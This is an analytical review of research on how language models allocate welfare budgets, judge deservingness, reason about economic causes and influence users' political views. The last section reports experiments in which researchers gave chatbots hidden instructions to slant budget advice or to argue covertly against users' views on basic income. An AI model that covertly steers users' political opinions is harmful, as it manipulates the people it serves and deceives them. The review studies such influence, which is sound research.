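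The researchers compared these budgets with the typical pattern of European social spending. Pensions take 40 to 45 per cent of real spending, but the models gave them an average of 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. Housing takes about 2 per cent, but the models gave it an average of 8.7 per cent in Spain and 8.2 per cent in Germany. No model came close to the real share for pensions. For Spain, Claude gave them the most (25.6 per cent) and GPT-4o the least (7.9 per cent). Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than they reflect government accounts.

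Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. Seven of the twelve areas, including education, justice and the environment, are not in the reference budget, and the models gave them about 40 per cent of the money. The prompt made a gap like this unavoidable because it set Spain's budget at 26 per cent of GDP, a figure for social spending that excludes schools, but told the models to pay for schools from it. Spain spends roughly 4 per cent of GDP on public education, which alone would use up about 15 per cent of the budget.

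The comparison is fairer if it keeps only the five areas that both budgets contain and rescales them to 100 per cent. The table does this, using the midpoints of the reference ranges and the models' averages. Where those averages differ by country, it uses the ones for Spain.

| Area | Models (%) | Reference (%) | Models, rescaled (%) | Reference, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3 | 42.5 | 26 | 49 |
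| Health | 18.6 | 27.5 | 31 | 32 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5.5 | 19 | 6 |
| Housing | 8.7 | 2.0 | 15 | 2 |
| Family | 5.9 | 9.0 | 10 | 10 |

The models' shares for health and family spending now nearly match the real ones, so the study's finding that models neglect both no longer holds. The models still shift money from pensions to housing and employment. They give pensions only about half their real share, and they exceed the real shares for housing and employment by more than before.

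The models may be reflecting public debate in their training data, but the prompt is a simpler possible explanation. It described Spain as having a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28 per cent, and large German cities as short of housing. A human expert given the same briefing would probably move money in the same direction. The researchers did not test a prompt without these descriptions, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

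People who divide money over a list tend to give something to every entry, so areas with more entries get more, and models may do the same. Seven of the 72 items concerned housing and five concerned pensions, so an equal split across items would have given housing 9.7 per cent and pensions 6.9 per cent. Compared with that split, the models gave more to pensions and slightly less to housing. Items such as the care of unaccompanied minors never received more than 1 per cent. The researchers interpret this as under-representation, but the length of the list helps to explain it, since the average item received only 1.4 per cent.

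### Differences between models and between countries

The study reports significance-test statistics that are larger than its number of runs allows. It compares the four models with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the runs by size and checks whether some models tend to rank higher. With 24 runs, the statistic cannot exceed 23, yet the paper reports 49.5 for justice in Spain. It compares pairs of models with the Mann-Whitney test, which counts how often a run from one model has a higher value than a run from the other. With six runs per model, the count cannot exceed 36, yet the paper reports 628 for Claude and DeepSeek on pensions.

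This is probably because the analysis treated every item in every run as a separate observation. Five pension items in six runs make 30 observations per model and up to 900 comparisons. But items in the same budget share a fixed total, so they are not independent and the reported p-values are unreliable. The largest gap is clear even without the p-values. Claude's six pension shares for Spain were all between 24 and 26 per cent, while GPT-4o's six averaged 7.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.35 points, so none of them could have been above about 13 per cent.

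Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had expected the American models to resemble one another and differ from the Chinese one, DeepSeek. Instead, Claude and DeepSeek were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany, while GPT-4o's correlation with Claude for Spain was 0.80. A correlation compares the pattern of high and low amounts and ignores their overall size, so it can be almost perfect even though Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and DeepSeek 16.4 per cent. For the same reason, it would not reveal a budget that failed to total 100 per cent. DeepSeek had the lowest share in most of the twelve Spanish areas and the highest in none, which is unlikely if all four budgets total 100 per cent. The result counts against a simple division between American and Chinese models, but with only one Chinese model, it is weak evidence that a developer's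 country makes no difference.

Most of the models divided the budget similarly for both countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave Spain and Germany almost identical budgets. Grok gave migration 3.4 per cent in Spain and 4.8 per cent in Germany, where the prompt mentioned more than two million refugees. Claude changed the most, putting pensions ahead of health in Spain (25.6 against 22.4 per cent) and health ahead of pensions in Germany (25.7 against 19.7 per cent). However, its German pension share varied from 15 to 26 per cent between runs.

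It is unclear how much the models should have adapted, because the researchers used the same European reference range for both countries. By their own figures, Spain spends 26 per cent of GDP on its social budget and 12.6 per cent on pensions. Pensions therefore make up 48 per cent of the social budget, which is above the reference range. Claude may also have changed its allocation only because the prompt described each country's problems. A prompt that named the country without describing it would better test whether a model knows how the two welfare states differ.

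Actual spending is not a standard of fairness either. An assistant that reproduced the real budget would be endorsing the status quo, and a young Spaniard who cannot afford the rent might say that 2 per cent for housing is the problem. But the models' budgets do not reflect why pensions take so much. In both countries most public pensions are social insurance, and a fall from 42.5 to 15.3 per cent would cut spending on them by almost two-thirds. The researchers' prompt encourages such cuts by presenting money that the state owes to contributors as money it is free to assign, which is a frame in Entman's sense.

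The models' justifications could show whether they accepted that frame. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán counted words in them and found that GPT-4o used "billion" about 400 times for each country, while Claude and DeepSeek wrote more about "support", "programs" and "care". Such counts cannot show whether a model defends pensions as something people have earned or as help for the elderly poor. Reading the pension entries and recording the reason given in each would show how the models frame pensions.

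### Blame in appeals for money

The deservingness criteria become relevant when models divide money between people rather than programmes. For FairFund-Bench, Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, and combined them with names that suggest the claimant's race and gender to make 600 appeals. Each hardship comes in five versions. In one set of rent appeals, the claimant either gives no cause, was laid off after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding better work, was fired for missing shifts because of drinking, or was fired for drinking and has now been sober for more than 30 days.

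In one task, the models divided $10,000 between several claimants. On average, claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had made a mildly blameworthy choice, who in turn received $691 more than those whose hardship had a stigmatised cause such as drinking. A statement that the claimant was putting things right added another $795, with a wide margin of error ($355 to $1,234). An equal share among five claimants would be $2,000, so a sentence or two about blame changed a claimant's share substantially.

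Names had much less effect, especially when the comparison was obvious. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When Lukk also varied the claimants' stories, the average gap between white claimants and other groups, whichever received more, rose from $36 to $121. Models may recognise the simple version as a test of bias, or it may resemble examples from their training. Blame had an effect even in simple comparisons, as models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of hardship varied.

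The benchmark also scores how closely each model follows the human pattern of helping blameless people first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 1.33 and 1.30, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 0.46. Each score is a standardised difference between the versions of an appeal, so a high score means that blame changes the outcome a lot. The human pattern comes from earlier survey research on the direction of people's judgements. Lukk did not have people divide the same $10,000, so the models could be considerably harsher or milder than the public.

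The larger limitation for comparing countries is the benchmark's choice of which criteria to vary. It varies control most thoroughly, keeps the claimant's attitude constant and leaves reciprocity implicit. A model could therefore score well without considering what a claimant has paid in, even though reciprocity dominated the German focus groups that Van Oorschot, Laenen and Rossetti studied. The setting is also American. Lukk modelled the appeals on 1.3 million campaigns from GoFundMe, a crowdfunding website. In many European countries, people would expect public programmes to cover much of the medical and tuition costs that these campaigners ask strangers to pay.

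In Aarøe and Petersen's study, Danes and Americans judged a welfare claimant alike when they had a description of him, but differed when they knew nothing about him. The appeals that give no cause for the claimant's need also leave a model without that information, so they would suit a study of framing import well. If a model treated the unexplained claimant more like the laid-off worker in Danish and more like the drinker in English, that would be evidence that its default image of people who need help differs between the two languages.

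### Equal shares and the largest total

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 for the fairest division in ten puzzles about dividing goods between people who value them differently. None of the puzzles involved blame or need. They compared the models' answers with those of people who had done the same puzzles in an earlier study.

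In one puzzle, three people have to share three goods and 5 units of money. The most natural division of the goods gives them shares they value at 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the person with 40 makes everyone equal. Among human participants, 55 per cent chose this simple form of redistribution. GPT-4o chose it in 8 of 100 attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

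The next table gives the percentage of answers, across all ten puzzles, that met each of five standards. A division is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. It is free of envy if nobody would prefer another person's share. An answer can meet several standards.

| | Largest total | Efficient | Free of envy | Best for the worst-off | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
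| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 68.7 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 39.7 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2 | 71.0 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 6.5 |

People chose the most equal division about four times as often as the models did. All four models were more likely than people to produce the largest total, and all but Gemini were more likely to choose an efficient division.

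Some of the models may have failed to find the equal division rather than rejected it. Four goods, three people and the option of discarding goods allow 256 divisions, and often only one is perfectly equal. The models tended to give each good in turn to someone who valued it highly, which seldom produces that division. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short menu of divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one in more than 60 per cent of its answers to each of five puzzles, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. The apparent preference for efficiency therefore came partly from weakness at solving puzzles, and current models are much better at those.

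The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked for the "most desirable" division, or one "acceptable by all", instead of the fairest, all four models moved towards the largest total. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which includes the newer Gemini 2.5 models, found that adding a generous or selfish persona to the prompt also changed which divisions some models judged fair. Dividing points in a puzzle is very different from designing a tax, but if this carries over to policy, a user who asks for the best tax system may read more about growth than one who asks for the fairest.

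### Ranking people who need housing

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) examines a real decision about scarce public help. Homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri, interview people who need housing and convert their answers into a vulnerability score, which caseworkers may use when deciding whom to help. The researchers had models compare pairs of households using the same interviews, then combined the results into a complete ranking. Because the records were confidential, they used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

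The models' rankings changed a great deal when the researchers repeated the procedure. For 698 families, the correlation between two runs was 0.13 for Llama and 0.28 for DeepSeek, where 1 would mean an identical order. The highest correlation between runs for any group was 0.48. The rankings also had almost no relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22.

The models' inconsistency between runs is a more serious finding than their disagreement with the official scores, because those scores are a doubtful standard. Critics have accused the main questionnaire of racial bias and of oversimplifying people's needs. Among families and young people, the scores hardly predicted whom caseworkers helped, and the models did no better. A model that departs from the scores may still rank people's vulnerability defensibly, but not if its order reverses from one run to the next.

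In *Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up on homelessness services and emergency rooms, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) separate this instability from contradictions within a single run. A model contradicts itself if it puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. If *T* is the number of such circles in a set of comparisons and *T*max is the largest number possible, the model's consistency is

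*ζ* = 1 − *T* / *T*max.

A model with no circular preferences scores 1. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three households, and with many households its score would be close to 0. Of three models, Llama always contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. A family's place in the queue can therefore look well founded on one measure and arbitrary on the other. Neither measure detects a model that is consistently unfair.

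Consistency also leaves open which principle a model should apply. In another part of the 2025 study, eight models, most of them larger, chose which of two households should get longer-term housing and which should get only emergency shelter. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight favoured the household with the lower risk, whereas American federal policy favours the more vulnerable. The models' choice has a respectable precedent in medical triage, which often gives priority to whoever would benefit most, though not in homelessness services. English law gives priority to groups such as families with children, while Scotland abolished its priority test in 2012.

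### Whose judgements count as human

In the division puzzles, the "humans" compared with models were 267 students at the University of Bonn, whom *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) surveyed in three classes in 2001. The finding that models give less weight to equality than people do is therefore, strictly, about how models compare with these students. Most of them studied economics, and 58 were taking a course on theories of distributive justice. Even within this one university, law students were generally more willing than economics students to accept an unequal division if it was efficient.

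Students elsewhere might have set a different benchmark. In *Allocating an indivisible good*, Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) gave the same problem to 758 students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia. Three farmers receive one plough, which only one of them can use. With it, John could add 120 kilograms to the harvest, Peter 60 and Mark 30. Almost everyone, from 94 per cent in Indonesia to 99 per cent in Belgium, made the efficient choice and gave John the plough, but they disagreed about how to share the extra grain. An equal split gives each farmer 40 kilograms, which is more than Mark could have produced with the plough. Belgian students were the most inclined to share equally, students in Burkina Faso gave more weight to innate ability, and Indonesian students focused on who had produced the grain.

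All three groups were students, so they do not represent their countries, and the study asked about a farm rather than a welfare state. Even so, a model could move closer to Belgian answers by moving away from Indonesian ones, and a single score for agreement with human values would measure only agreement with whichever group the researchers sampled.

Even if a benchmark uses judgements from the right country, it is unclear whether a model should copy them. Lukk uses the deservingness criteria to describe how people judge and is strongly concerned that models reproduce the punishment of stigmatised causes, even though the benchmark counts a higher score as better alignment. There is a case for following a country's judgements when a model explains its debates, because users need to know which reasons people there find convincing. The case is much weaker when a model helps to decide a welfare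 claim, because welfare law often exists to protect people whom their neighbours would not choose to help.

The relevant facts also depend on the programme. In Germany, a worker who quits without good reason usually has to wait 12 weeks for unemployment benefit, so the law considers whether the worker had control over losing the job. The same worker's child benefit continues, because it does not depend on why a parent is out of work. A model that gave less to everyone who had resigned would agree with a common human judgement but would misapply the rules for child benefit.

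## What models say taxes and benefits do

Two people who agree on what the unemployed deserve may still disagree about benefits because one expects a higher benefit to keep claimants out of work for months and the other expects it to make little difference. An assistant that tells a user which of them is right supports one side's policy, even if it never mentions fairness. In Entman's terms, it supplies the causal part of a frame.

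### How an estimate becomes a recommendation

*Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2024) combined 57 studies of how benefits affect the length of unemployment. It measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which unemployment lengthens when benefits rise by 1 per cent. Cohen and Ganong predict an elasticity of 0.34 for the average American worker, so raising benefits by 10 per cent would lengthen a 20-week spell by about five days. The simple average of the published estimates is 0.43, which is probably too high because statistically significant results were at least eight times as likely to be published as other results.

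They then used a standard formula for the best replacement rate *r*, the share of former pay that the benefit replaces:

*γ*(0.222 − 0.265*r*) = *ε* / 0.95.

The left side is the value of protection. Without benefits, American households cut their spending by 22.2 per cent when a worker loses a job. A higher *r* makes the cut smaller, and *γ* measures how strongly people dislike the cut. The right side is the cost of longer unemployment, where *ε* is the elasticity and 0.95 is the employment rate.

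With *γ* at 2, an elasticity *ε* of 0.34 gives a best rate of about 16 per cent, while 0.43 gives a best rate of zero. Cohen and Ganong prefer 28 per cent, because they also let the elasticity fall as benefits fall. With *γ* at 3, an elasticity of 0.34 would give about 39 per cent. People who argue about benefits may therefore disagree about *γ* or *ε*, and an assistant that gets *ε* wrong will mislead them whatever their values.

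### Findings that divide the two sides

To test whether models' causal beliefs lean one way, researchers need questions with known answers. For *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting, and a direction (positive, negative, none or mixed).

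Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, then looked for findings on which political expectations differ. They used four language models to predict the direction of effect that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect for every finding. For example, supporters of free markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce jobs, while supporters of intervention do not. They counted a finding as contested if the models' majority answers for the two sides differed.

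This produced 1,056 contested findings. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of them, the interventionist side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. The researchers gave 20 models the setting, cause and outcome of each finding and asked for the direction of the effect. The *accuracy gap* is a model's accuracy on findings that fit interventionist expectations minus its accuracy on findings that fit market ones.

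| Model | Finding fits interventionist view (% correct) | Finding fits market view (% correct) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 70.3 | 59.8 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 models had a positive gap, while Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models had slightly negative gaps. The average gap was 20.2 points for health care, 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 for trade.

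The welfare figure comes from about 90 findings. If these divide between the two sides in the same proportion as the whole set, about 39 of them fit market expectations, and each one changes accuracy on that side by more than two percentage points. The welfare category also probably leaves out many findings about unemployment insurance, one of the main parts of the welfare state. Lee and colleagues sorted findings by the subject codes that economists attach to their papers, and the code for unemployment insurance belongs to labour economics, where the gap was more moderate.

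### A political lean or a good guess

A positive gap need not mean that a model is biased. Interventionist expectations were right in 57.7 per cent of the 878 cases, so a model that has absorbed the economics literature should lean that way when it is unsure. Suppose a model knows 30 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, picking the interventionist direction 57.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would be

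0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4 per cent

on interventionist findings and

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6 per cent

on market ones. That is almost exactly what the average model scored.

This calculation ignores answers of "none" and "mixed". Judging from the published averages, guessing at the base rate would explain perhaps 7 of the 10.5 points once those answers are included. Among the models' answers that matched either side's expectation, 59.5 per cent were interventionist, less than two points above the share among the findings. Because guessing at the base rate produces a gap, a gap of zero is not quite neutral either. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the interventionist answer somewhat less often than the findings warranted.

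Lee and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because the market findings were harder. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, then paired findings of the same subject and difficulty, 352 on each side. The gap fell only to 9.5 points and was still positive for the same 17 models. This makes it less likely that difficulty explains the result, but GPT-5-mini is an imperfect rater because it was given the published result before rating each finding and was one of the 20 models tested, with a gap of 9.7 points.

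Matching also doesn't correct for guessing at the base rate. It makes the two groups equal in size, but a model that leans towards interventionist answers when unsure will still do better on one group than the other. A better test would measure, for each subject, whether each model gives interventionist answers more often than the evidence justifies. Even then, the published evidence may be skewed, as Cohen and Ganong found for unemployment benefits.

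The ideological labels are another weak point, since they too came from language models. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of them, and one accepted 94 per cent and the other 98 per cent. But the professors saw each label and only had to say whether it was valid, which is an easier test to pass than having them choose the same label independently.

The labels also rest on an American division. In the instructions, the two sides were "economic liberal", which meant favouring redistribution and regulation, and "economic conservative". In much of Europe, an economic liberal favours markets. The division itself doesn't always fit other countries either. Swedish trade unions, for instance, have long opposed a legal minimum wage because they prefer to set pay through collective agreements.

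Some of the lean probably comes from pretraining. Two Qwen models already had gaps of 9.9 and 11.5 points before post-training, and these grew to 20.3 and 16.4 points afterwards. The most recent models in the study had smaller or slightly negative gaps, so the average may overstate the lean of current assistants.

### Rating policies for "Country X"

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) reversed the design by telling models what a policy would do and asking whether to adopt it. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker in an unnamed "Country X" and scored five policies from 0 to 100: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each proposal came with forecasts for seven outcomes, each in one of two versions. Chupilkin ran each of the resulting 128 combinations per policy 100 times, for 64,000 answers. This is a *conjoint experiment*,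 which varies several features at once to find out how much each one matters. He repeated the stimulus scenario with four other models.

The table shows how many points the score changed when an outcome was high rather than low.

| Outcome | GPT-4o mini, five policies | Five models, stimulus only |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 | −26.0 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 | −13.3 |
| Inequality | −14.3 | −13.1 |
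| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 | −11.3 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −10.4 |
| Inflation | −7.1 | −5.8 |
| Growth | +2.9 | +2.1 |

Chupilkin concludes that the models are left of centre because they gave more weight to jobs and equality than to growth, debt or inflation. But this ranking depends heavily on the forecasts he chose. Growth rose by half a percentage point even in the low-growth version, so no policy shown to the models reduced growth. The two inequality forecasts were a 2-point rise and a 2-point fall in the Gini coefficient, a large difference for one policy to make. A smaller change in inequality, or a forecast of recession, could have reversed the order of equality and growth.

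He also had no human answers for comparison. Conservative finance ministers worry about unemployment too, so this kind of score cannot show that a model leans left until someone gives the same scenarios to people with known politics. The experiment is also little help in understanding framing across countries, because Country X has no debt rules, unemployment insurance or parties. Naming Germany, whose constitution limits government borrowing, might lead models to give public debt more weight, which would be easy to test.

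### Whose economies the findings describe

Lee and colleagues do not report which countries their 10,490 findings come from, but the choice of journals suggests that the United States dominates. Three top economics journals supplied 1,449 of the 2,595 papers in EconCausal. In a 2018 count, Laslier found that 60 per cent of the nationally focused empirical articles those journals published in 2014 used American data.

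The focus on the United States seems to come more from what the leading journals select than from what economists study. *U.S. and them*, by Das, Do and colleagues, examined 76,046 empirical papers from 1985 to 2004. Richer countries attracted more research per person, and the United States was not unusual for its income. But papers about it were much more likely to appear in the most prestigious journals, which published only 1.5 per cent of the papers about other countries. A model that scores well on EconCausal may therefore be most accurate about American results, and its score would not show how well it predicts the effects of a Turkish or Brazilian programme.

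### Why an effect may not travel

The same policy can change people's incentives by different amounts in different systems. Suppose a parent can earn 1,000 a month and the government introduces a tax credit of 200 for people in work. In a country where she would receive nothing without a job, the credit raises her gain from working from 1,000 to 1,200. If she would lose 800 in benefits by taking the job, the credit doubles her gain from 200 to 400. If the authorities also count the credit as income and reduce her housing benefit by the same amount, her gain stays at 200. A sound American study of such a credit could therefore be a poor guide to the other two cases.

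Cohen and Ganong's estimates vary in a similar way. They predict an elasticity of 0.29 for the level of benefits in Florida, where benefits replace about a third of pay for at most 12 weeks, and 0.52 in France, where benefits replace about two-thirds for up to two years. The elasticities for extending the time limit differ even more, at 0.14 in Florida and 0.80 in France. But the French figure depends partly on Norwegian studies of unusually long benefits, and without those studies the elasticity rises much less with the length of entitlement.

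Cash transfers in poorer countries differ even more from American programmes. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, re-analysed seven randomised trials of government programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the payments discouraged work. This is consistent with the research on unemployment insurance, because an unemployed worker loses that benefit by taking a job. Programmes in countries with many informal workers often judge need by housing and possessions instead, so earning more next month may not reduce a family's payment. An assistant that answers a question about Indonesian transfers with American findings on work incentives would be applying results from a different kind of programme.

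Economists use the term *external validity* for how well a result predicts effects in places that nobody has studied. *From Local to Global* (2019) argues that judging this is mostly speculation when there are only a few studies from a limited range of settings. Even evidence from a single country can be hard to interpret. Economists reached conflicting conclusions about whether longer unemployment benefits reduced American employment after the 2008 crisis. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Do extended U.S. unemployment insurance benefits reduce employment?* attributes the conflict partly to differences in data. Some economists used local figures that came in part from a statistical model, while others used administrative records.

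### How models carry findings across settings

In EconCausal, Lee and colleagues tested whether models can predict when a finding does not transfer to another setting. They paired 415 findings with comparable ones from elsewhere, for example matching a finding on insurance subsidies in a Chinese province with one from a subsidised American insurance exchange. They gave 19 models the first result and asked them to predict the second. When the two results had the same direction, the models were right 87.7 per cent of the time. In the 124 pairs where the directions differed, accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent, and the models repeated the first result almost as often as they gave the right answer.

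The example itself caused some of the errors. Without it, the models were right about 55.8 per cent of those 124 findings, and an unrelated example lowered this only to 51.8 per cent. The settings differed in period and population as well as country, so the test does not isolate the effect of moving between countries. But it suggests a risk for assistants that search the web, since an American study in the search results could bias the answer towards its own conclusion. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 80.6 per cent of these cases right, compared with 33.9 per cent for GPT-4o.

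Adding information about the setting raised the models' average accuracy from 68.0 to 73.6 per cent. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that models predicted effect sizes with small errors when they had researchers' written study plans. Users rarely provide that much detail. When Lee and colleagues removed the setting and offered "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for only 6.8 per cent of the economics questions. Newer models may be more cautious, but the researchers ran this check only on GPT-4o.

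### An answer that states its scope

Suppose a user asks whether raising unemployment benefit in Germany would keep people out of work. A careful answer might read as follows.

> Higher benefits would probably keep claimants unemployed somewhat longer. Research from several countries suggests that raising benefits by 10 per cent lengthens unemployment by roughly 3 to 5 per cent, and by more where benefits are already generous. German studies are a better guide here than American ones. The effect on total employment is less certain, because when some people search less, others may find jobs more easily. Whether the extra protection outweighs the drawbacks depends on how much you value each.

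The answer gives the size of the effect as well as its direction. This matters because people on both sides of the debate can accept that benefits lengthen unemployment and still disagree about whether they do so by five days or five months. The answer also includes where the evidence comes from and a feature of the German system that could change the result. It separates the effect on claimants from the effect on the whole labour market, for which Cohen and Ganong found only five suitable studies.

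For a user in Nigeria, which has no national unemployment insurance, the same figures would be misleading even with a warning attached. Evidence on cash transfers in countries with similar labour markets would be more useful.

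## Whether a model's framing changes users' views

An imported frame matters more if users adopt it. Testing whether they do requires experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and then ask for their opinions, because comparing models' answers cannot show how users respond.

### Dividing a city's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on public spending. In it, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, acted as mayors dividing money among public safety, education, veteran services and welfare. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral.

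The table shows how people changed their budgets after talking to a model from the other political side, in percentage points of the total.

| Area | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved welfare spending in the model's direction, but less than they moved education spending. Their changes in welfare spending differed from those of people who had talked to the neutral model, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance for both Democrats (p = 0.08) and Republicans (p = 0.06). With only about 50 people in each combination of party and model, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The form also used the label "welfare", which Americans like far less than "assistance to the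 poor", and another label might have produced different budgets.

Fisher's study showed that a slanted chatbot could change how people divide public money, but it used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current assistants. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite the study as a reason to worry about the budgets that models write themselves. Unlike Fisher's liberal and conservative models, however, their four models were not instructed to take a side.

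### Arguing in passing and arguing openly

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted assistant in conditions closer to everyday use. Their topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 registered voters recruited in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

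For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income. The assistant was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Everyone else had an unmodified assistant. The researchers had also assigned 632 of the people with unmodified assistants to have a single conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About 510 of them answered the survey.

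| Outcome | Covert argument, eight weeks | Open argument, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A standard deviation measures how widely opinions in the sample are spread. The covert shift of 1 percentage point is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the shift on the attitude scale is only just distinguishable.

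One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered it. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people whom the argument did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by 0.51, the amount by which the hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once:

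0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity cannot fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

British experiments show how much further models can move people when they are trying to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. Professional canvassers managed 7 points. Elite competitive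 debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, managed 8. (These points measure average movement along a scale, so they are not comparable with the 21-point shift in the American experiment, which counts people changing sides.)

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

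When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

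There is less evidence from other countries. In 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments with chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland. The Spokesman-Review reported that the chatbots tried to win support for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, the Canadian and Polish results resembled the American ones, and the effect fell by more than half when the chatbots could not use facts and evidence. Deliberate persuasion by chatbots therefore works in more than one political system, at least on the choice of a candidate.

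### Influence without an argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the model a conclusion to promote. *Unintended framing* occurs when an answer is meant to inform but still includes some options, causes and people and leaves out others. For example, if a user asks what governments can do about child poverty, the model might describe tax credits for working parents, food aid and stricter enforcement of child maintenance, without recommending any of them. If it never mentions a universal child allowance, the user may not realise that this is an option.

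Users often ask questions that leave room for this kind of influence. In another part of their experiment, Fisher and colleagues had participants use the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics. In about 81 per cent of opening questions, participants asked what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent of participants sought the model's opinion. Even the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on two topics that liberals tend to support, including multifamily housing. The model's framing may have caused the shift, but no group read about the topics elsewhere, so participants may just have liked the ideas once they knew what they were.

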